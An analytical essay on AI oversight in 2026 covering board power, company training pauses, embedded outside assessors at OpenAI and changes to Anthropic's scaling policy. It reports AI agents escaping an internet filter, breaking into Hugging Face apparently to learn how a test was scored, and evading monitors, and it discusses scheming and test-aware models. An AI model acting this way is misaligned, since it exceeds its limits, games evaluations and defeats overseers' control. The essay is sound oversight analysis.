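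Anthropic's 50.1% share puts its ordinary investors in much the same position as Meta's. The difference is the trust's four board seats, so the trust's independence deserves more scrutiny than any other part of the structure. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which includes a board committee, so they may also set up new bodies.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

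On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company's rules allowed the board to do this without the investors' permission, because it controlled the business through the non-profit. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

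An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused the dismissal, though people often tell it as a story about safety. The exact dynamics are still in dispute. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, though it is good evidence about how far a board's legal power extends when the staff side with the chief executive. The employees and investors had no vote on the dismissal, but the employees could leave and the investors could withhold money, and losing either would have left the company worth very little.

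The board complained that Altman hadn't been candid. If that was true, the directors had been overseeing him with incomplete information. Even if they had misjudged him and couldn't convince the staff otherwise, they would have been in a stronger position with their own source of facts, such as an assessor who reported directly to them.

Halting one release might be easier than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a six-week delay, and they can check a specific safety finding if the committee publishes one. California's memorandum provides this narrower power, which is one reason to think it could work where the 2023 board failed. Nobody can be sure until the committee uses it against management's wishes.

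If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the staff wanted him back, the founders and employees might not have to threaten to leave. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they could use their votes to overrule the trust. That would be more orderly than what happened at OpenAI, but it would also make the same outcome easier to reach.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's first training pauses came in August. That same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

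In September, OpenAI went further and announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links it instead to incidents from the summer. Both explanations rely on OpenAI's disclosures about its own systems.

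A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. Reuters (2026) relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

In each of these cases, the evidence came mainly from inside the company, and the company presented the decision as its own. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust demanded any of the pauses, approved them or only heard about them. The two bodies may have played a large part in private, but an outsider can't count the pauses as independent oversight without evidence that an independent body was involved.

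OpenAI's leaders gave up training time and a planned release while their rivals were still selling new models. That counts as evidence about management, and it is more than cynics would have predicted. But a purely selfish company might have paused too, because an agent that attacks another business or probes a government website can lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. A harder test would be whether the company would hold back a model that was profitable, popular and dangerous only in ways that customers couldn't see.

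### Independent power or informed managers

The argument for independence is that oversight means little unless somebody can act against the company's commercial interest. Managers are under pressure from competitors, investors and their own staff, and they have usually spent months on the model they are judging. If only they can stop a release, the company's safety depends on their resisting that pressure. Anthropic, which has more elaborate protections than most of its rivals, has already said that whether it keeps its risks acceptably low depends on what those rivals do.

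The counterargument is that managers know far more than outsiders and can act much sooner. No board committee could meet quickly enough to handle OpenAI's 30-minute limit on top-priority alerts. A trustee who sees only a summary might also block a harmless model because it sounds frightening, or approve a dangerous one because the summary is reassuring. The 2026 pauses support this counterargument, at least on speed.

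But the reply is an argument for letting managers stop a model, not for letting them alone decide when to start again. After the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By then the emergency was over, and there was time to show the evidence to the Safety and Security Committee and wait for its answer. Most releases also leave time for this, because companies plan them weeks ahead.

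The better rule would let any senior safety manager halt training or a release immediately, and would require an independent body's consent to restart the work or to release a model above the highest threshold. Managers would have to present what they know to the body, so their knowledge would still inform the decision. The body would need its own technical advisers and the right to question staff without their managers present, or it would approve whatever it received. This process would take the companies some time and occasionally delay a good product, which seems reasonable for models that their own developers place in the most dangerous category.

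OpenAI is closer to this rule than Anthropic because its committee can already halt a release and could routinely require its consent before one. Anthropic's board could give its safety and risk committee the same power by resolution. At both companies, the evidence to look for is a dated case in which managers wanted to release a model, the independent body refused, and the model stayed unreleased until that body was satisfied.

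## Testing outside oversight: what assessors may see, whom they may ask and what they may publish

A committee that can halt a release needs facts from someone other than the managers who want to go ahead, and outside assessors could supply them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let assessors work inside the company, but by December one of OpenAI's assessors was complaining publicly about how little it could see.

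### What each kind of check can find

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write code, and the model sometimes switches off a monitoring tool so that it can finish a task faster. The chances of an outsider finding this depend on the kind of check:

- Someone who tests the company's products through a public interface has no chance, because the model isn't on sale yet.
- An assessor who tests the finished model shortly before release could set up a similar task and might catch it misbehaving.
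- An assessor who reviews the company's own risk report would learn of the problem only if staff had noticed it and written it down.
- An investigator who arrives after an accident can reconstruct one failure in detail, but nobody calls an investigator about a failure that nobody has noticed.
- An embedded assessor could search the records of what the model did and ask engineers what worries them, if the terms allow both.

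Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026. According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, the tests covered strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. Apollo compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the main limits of even a careful test of this kind. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo wants to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in this argument. But its research with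 OpenAI found that models may change their behaviour when they detect a test, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes.

Several published frameworks describe how thorough an outside check is, but each covers a different aspect. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access by how much of the system an assessor can reach. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance by how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out the minimum conditions under which assessors should work. An assessor can therefore have deep access and still provide little assurance, for example if they get the complete weights of one model for a week but the company chooses the model and the week.

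### The Hugging Face attack and the promise of access

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

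OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on site, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright. The investigators at first had two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

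The investigation was therefore incomplete, as the investigators made clear, but it gave the public a much fuller account of the attack than a test of a finished model could have.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or security limits. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

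In about three weeks, two outsiders found flaws that OpenAI evidently hadn't fixed by itself, which is good evidence that embedded assessment can improve safety. The publication terms were much worse. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose that it had done so. The assessors said they expected more transparency in future.

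On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to host embedded assessors with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI soon published its own proposals for this. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles, including time to fix a finding before publication.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

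### OpenAI's pilot, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the rules for assessors under scope, a secure workspace, disputes, discussions with staff, conflicts of interest, and publication. The terms differ between assessors, so each assessor's own description of its terms is the best guide to how these rules work.

Each assessment starts with a scope that both sides agree on. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run that OpenAI has made available. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims and specific models and periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can ask for more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This term is valuable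 because it prevents OpenAI from keeping a refusal secret.

The assessors work on site with OpenAI's equipment. OpenAI has good reasons for this: a stolen model or training method could be very valuable, and AI companies worry that assessors might take what they learn to a rival. But the assessors can't be sure that their searches on the company's computers are private. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the models, which makes it less dependent on OpenAI's tools.

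If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and directly to the Safety and Security Committee, the body on the non-profit's side that can halt a release. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

This may be the best feature of the pilot, because it gives the committee a source of information besides OpenAI's managers. But the terms Transluce describes don't give the committee a deadline for settling disputes, and a month-long dispute could use up most of a six-week assessment.

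### Interviews, attestations and conflicts of interest

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that both sides must keep a record of formal conversations. If an employee who isn't authorised approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

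That last rule could defeat much of the purpose of having people on site. An employee who believes her manager is ignoring a safety problem may be willing to tell an assessor quietly, but much less so if the assessor must first tell the company. OpenAI needs some control over who discusses its secrets, but it could protect them by requiring assessors to keep such conversations confidential.

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

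For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that the monitors on an internal model were off for a weekend. Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation and check the monitoring records for the gap. If OpenAI refused the attestation and the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo couldn't publish the engineer's claim. It could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant, so readers would at least know that a question remained open. The rule has a fair purpose, since the engineer might have misunderstood what she saw, but it works only if the assessor can check the facts independently.

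OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest through disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period temporarily bars someone from moving into a role that conflicts with their previous one. It can protect a company from an assessor who takes its secrets to a competitor. It can also protect the public from an assessor who writes a gentler report in the hope of a job at the company. A reader should check that the rule covers both moves, because a company has a much stronger motive to restrict moves to competitors.

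OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for an objection, but a company could use a vague concern about confidentiality to keep out a known critic. It would therefore help if assessors could report that OpenAI had rejected somebody.

### Redaction and publication

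Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it could look bad.

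The protection is limited because almost any damaging fact about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI will often have a legitimate reason to remove the evidence for a criticism. If Apollo then published a conclusion that OpenAI disputed, readers would have no way to tell which was right. Apollo can, however, explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, which is a clear improvement on the summer's terms.

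Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category could cover most of what an embedded assessor learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The rule is stricter for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but may not publish any results about it. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its users, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. The Hugging Face attack began during internal testing, so the publication ban covers some of the results that matter most.

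OpenAI's protocols also include a "responsible disclosure" period, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. Computer security researchers have long accepted such delays because publishing a working attack too early would help criminals. That reason doesn't apply to every finding. If an assessor discovers that OpenAI's tests miss most cases of deception, publishing the finding may embarrass the company without helping an attacker, so a long delay would mainly benefit the company.

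None of the terms Transluce describes requires OpenAI to fix the problems Transluce finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. In this pilot, a finding is most likely to affect a decision through the Safety and Security Committee, which can choose not to act.

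### Four assessments compared

The table uses Apollo's and Transluce's own announcements. For METR and Goodfire, it uses OpenAI's description of their work.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? |
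| Extent | Six people for four months | One training run at first; a broader test of monitoring under discussion | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 | A continuing collaboration |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |
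| Main readers | The public | OpenAI and the public | The public and the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's researchers |

The pilot will involve far more work than the summer's investigation, in which three people spent six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people will work for about 17 weeks, or roughly 500 working days in total. The extra time should let them check what AI agents tell them about the records instead of relying on it.

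Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes four areas of study: whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the evidence supports OpenAI on all four, the company will have a strong case that its models aren't scheming. If Apollo can examine only some, a model might still be misbehaving where Apollo couldn't look.

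OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A survey of incidents could show whether the attack was exceptional, which a study of a single training run probably can't do.

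Transluce will examine the tests themselves. This is useful because OpenAI relies on their results when deciding whether a model is safe, and a perfect score means little if the test misses the kind of deception it is meant to catch. For the 2027 follow-up, OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results influence its release decisions, which would address the question of authority more directly than anything in the first six weeks.

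Goodfire differs from the other three assessors because its main objective is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire probably shouldn't count as an independent assessor, which would leave OpenAI with three. thezvi also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a future acquisition creates an obvious conflict of interest, even if Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

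### Is this "employee-like access"?

Transluce says that its access in its own pilot "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism of the whole programme. She told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that nobody had access to Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use.

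The lack of access to Slack matters because an employee in an interview describes a decision from memory and knows that an assessor is listening. Messages show what people said at the time and who disagreed, and they help the assessor decide whom to interview next. Giving assessors every message would expose personal matters and commercial secrets unrelated to safety. OpenAI could instead give them access to only the channels where staff discuss safety tests, incidents and releases.

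Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's part of the programme extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step. thezvi agrees that they are worth having, but his main objection is that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

That gap is serious because so many disputes about OpenAI concern its conduct. For example, the Preparedness Framework requires a halt to development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI continued some work on Astra in August, and it is unclear whether that complied with the requirement. An employee with access to the right records could probably find out in a few days. The four assessors might learn a great deal about how OpenAI's models behave without learning whether the company complied.

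OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. OpenAI adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

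These are good arguments for starting with a limited pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. "Employee-like" is a loose term, since few employees at a large company can see everything. But employees can message a colleague without asking permission, and most stay longer than six weeks. OpenAI links the pilot to its commitments under the White House Accord but, as thezvi notes, it didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI could clear this up by saying whether the pledge still stands and giving a date for meeting it.

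### The dismissed researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed shortly before it announced the pilot. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

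Another, Mikita Balesni, says that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three argue that the pilot's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. A company may dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. But the dismissed employees also saw the negotiations from the inside, and what they say about access is consistent with Transluce's published terms.

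Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. An engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders may say as little as possible, even in an approved interview. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an embedded assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. The rule would also protect the company, because employees would know which secrets they had to keep.

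### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained about its access, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

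Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Infobae reports that this is a reinforcement learning run. Chen's account contradicts Meinke's description less than Chen's tone suggests, because a reinforcement learning run, even a very large one, is only one part of a model's training. They seem to disagree about whether this is all the access Apollo will get or only the start.

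Apollo set out to assess four claims. Records from one run could help it judge whether that run rewarded subversive behaviour, and perhaps whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind that behaviour, but they couldn't show what models did when OpenAI's staff used them for ordinary work. Nightingale argues that the access is insufficient to assess the four claims and expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so its memo and her earlier criticism aren't independent opinions.

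OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, so a narrow start might be part of the plan. But even for the first stage, it had promised access to selected "models", in the plural, as well as to training data and monitoring systems. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't establish how far OpenAI has departed from the agreement. A public list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce plans to publish, would make such disputes much easier to judge.

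Chen has a point that public complaints can make a negotiation harder, and other companies may hesitate to invite assessors who criticise them within weeks. But an assessor in Apollo's position has few other ways to put pressure on its host. If Apollo had waited until its final report to mention the problem, it would have been too late to widen the assessment.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and a reader can judge it the same way. Earlier outside checks on Anthropic, such as METR's review of its sabotage report and the few days that Apollo and UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave assessors much less than employee-like access. Outsiders can still learn important things about the company. An NPR article on the value of outside evaluators mentions a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to develop its models faster. That report worried people who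 fear that AI will soon build its own successors.

*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development describes what he wants from AI legislation and steps that Anthropic has already taken alone. But a chief executive's essay is weak evidence about assessors' access. Altman's pledge sounded generous too, and its limits became clear only when OpenAI's assessors described the conditions they had accepted.

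The most useful documents on Anthropic's programme would come from its assessors. These documents should show whether an assessor can read internal messages, speak to any employee in confidence and publish results about unreleased models. It would be especially valuable if assessors could check whether Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has revised that policy often, so assessors would also need to know which version applied to each decision.

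### Assessors who want to be invited back

A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that assessors want companies to invite them back. This is a problem even when the company doesn't pay them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the two haven't settled the details, so it will be writing its first report while it negotiates the next assessment. METR is in a similar position, because its second assessment depends on agreeing a scope with OpenAI.

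There is no sign that any of these assessors has softened a finding, and Apollo's public complaint suggests that at least one is willing to displease the company it assesses. The risk is greater over several years, because if companies keep inviting the assessors who complain least, assessors as a group will gradually become more lenient even if each one is honest.

Pooled funding is the remedy with the best evidence, since environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them. AI companies could pay into a fund that hires the assessors. This would help assessors that charge a fee, but it would do little for Transluce, which needs access more than it needs OpenAI's money. A fund could solve the access problem only if companies also agreed to admit any assessor it chose.

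Having a third party assign assessors goes further, and California has proposals along these lines. Companies then couldn't use their choice of assessor to reward leniency. But few organisations can do this work, and some of them also work for the company's competitors. A company could reasonably object to a team that included someone about to join a rival. The third party could let the company reject a particular person for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but keep the final choice for itself. It could also appoint assessors for several years at a time, so they wouldn't worry about the next invitation while writing each report.

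Giving assessors the right to disclose limits on their access is the easiest remedy to adopt because it requires no new institution. Apollo and Transluce already have this right in some form. But disclosure can't replace the missing evidence, and a company that expects a bad result may prefer to withhold information and accept an inconclusive report. Disclosure would work better if the company couldn't release its most dangerous models until an assessor had reached a conclusion.

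Having a third party assign assessors would probably do the most to protect their independence, but it will take time and may require a law. Companies could grant full disclosure rights now. OpenAI could start by letting all its assessors publish every request it refuses, as Transluce plans to do.

### Reading an assessor's report

Apollo and Transluce have both said that they will describe the limits of their work, and it makes sense to read that part before the findings. The most useful details are:

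- what the assessor asked for and didn't get
- which conclusions rest on evidence that the company removed
- whether the company declined any attestations
- which models and dates the findings cover
- whether anyone outside the company has checked the repairs

A report's date matters because OpenAI's models change within months, and the report may describe one that the company has already replaced. If Apollo finds no subversion in one training run, that is good news about that run, but it doesn't show that the next model will behave as well.

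Assessors who report "We found no evidence of deception" may have searched complete records thoroughly or looked briefly at a small sample. A good report would include how many records they examined, how they chose them and how likely their method was to catch deception. One way to measure that likelihood is to plant known examples of deception among the records and count how many the assessors find. If they find only half, they have probably missed some real examples too.

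## Checking what holds a company to its plan

An assessor may show that a company broke its safety plan, but someone else has to impose consequences. Companies can bind themselves in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | Example | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute | Nobody directly | Bad publicity, departing staff, perhaps a claim of deception |
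| Policy the company can amend | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's own board | Much the same, and the company can change the rule instead |
| Industry body | The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | The body, if its members give it the power | Whatever the members agree |
| Voluntary accord with government | The White House Accord | No agency | Political displeasure |
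| Law with penalties | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

The wording of a commitment can matter as much as its place in this table. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies present. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Nobody could prove that a company had broken this principle, because it doesn't specify what share is proportionate or who would decide.

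A precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could punish AI companies that break public commitments. This gives some force even to a promise with no other means of enforcement, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep future promises vague.

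### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example of what a company can do with a policy it controls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version, from 2023, in which Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

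Version 3, effective 24 February 2026, replaced that general duty with narrower ones that depend on competitors. These duties apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
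| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and its competitors would not all be safe, so neither duty to delay would apply. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as version 3.1 makes explicit, and it did pause some risky training in August. But if it carried on, an outsider could no longer accuse it of breaking the policy.

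Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made the same argument to *TIME*, asking why the company should make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

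Anthropic also gives three practical reasons:

- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low without proving that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
- Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the political climate had turned against regulation.
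- Some of the strictest protections may be impossible for one company. A RAND report on preventing the theft of models describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and openly backing away from the pledge does seem better.

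Critics still see the retreat as a serious loss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead release models when it finds its own arguments reasonable. He credits the company for admitting the change before it had to choose between the pledge and a product. A personal post by someone at Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. If so, the old pledge was never as firm as many people thought. That supports the critics' general point about voluntary policies, even if it clears Anthropic of bad faith.

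The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply, at reasonable cost. It amended the policy when compliance looked likely to become very expensive. Other companies' policies will probably follow the same pattern, so a record of compliance at low cost is weak evidence of what a company will do when the cost is high.

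### Reading an amendment clause

An amendment clause should state who can change the policy, who must agree, and how much notice the public gets. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object, but the clause doesn't require its consent. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no notice.

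The date of an amendment is also worth checking against the company's plans. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and that same month it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic said the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be correct, but outsiders had little time to dispute it before the standard was applied.

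Some of Anthropic's other rules make a breach easier to discover. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Staff can report violations anonymously and can choose to report to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. However, the annual review doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were sound, and the board can amend these rules too.

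A stronger clause would require the trust's consent and 60 days' public notice for any change that weakens a duty. It would also keep the old rule in force for any model already in training. Anthropic could still correct mistakes, respond to new evidence, and strengthen its rules immediately.

### What happens if a competitor moves first

Other companies' plans contain similar exceptions. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it might not adopt the framework's protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

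Meta's 2025 framework had a less obvious version of this. Its highest threshold covered models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model might not meet it if a rival had already released one with the same dangerous ability.

A fair argument for these clauses is that withholding a model may prevent little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But when several companies have them, one careless release can loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI's clause is better than most because the company must announce when it uses the clause. A reader should look for that duty, and for any requirement to tighten the rules again once the rival has fixed its safeguards.

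### The planned industry body

A shared set of rules could reduce this problem. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The three had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They do not appear to have launched the body by early December.

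The fullest public account of the AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is in Chinese. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Accrediting auditors would fill a gap. The planners hadn't decided whether the body would test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers at first, though the body's standards could later cover any sufficiently capable model.

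The list of possible scientific advisers, some of whom had not been approached, included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject very well, but METR assesses these companies, and Barnes would need to stay out of any decision about METR's own accreditation.

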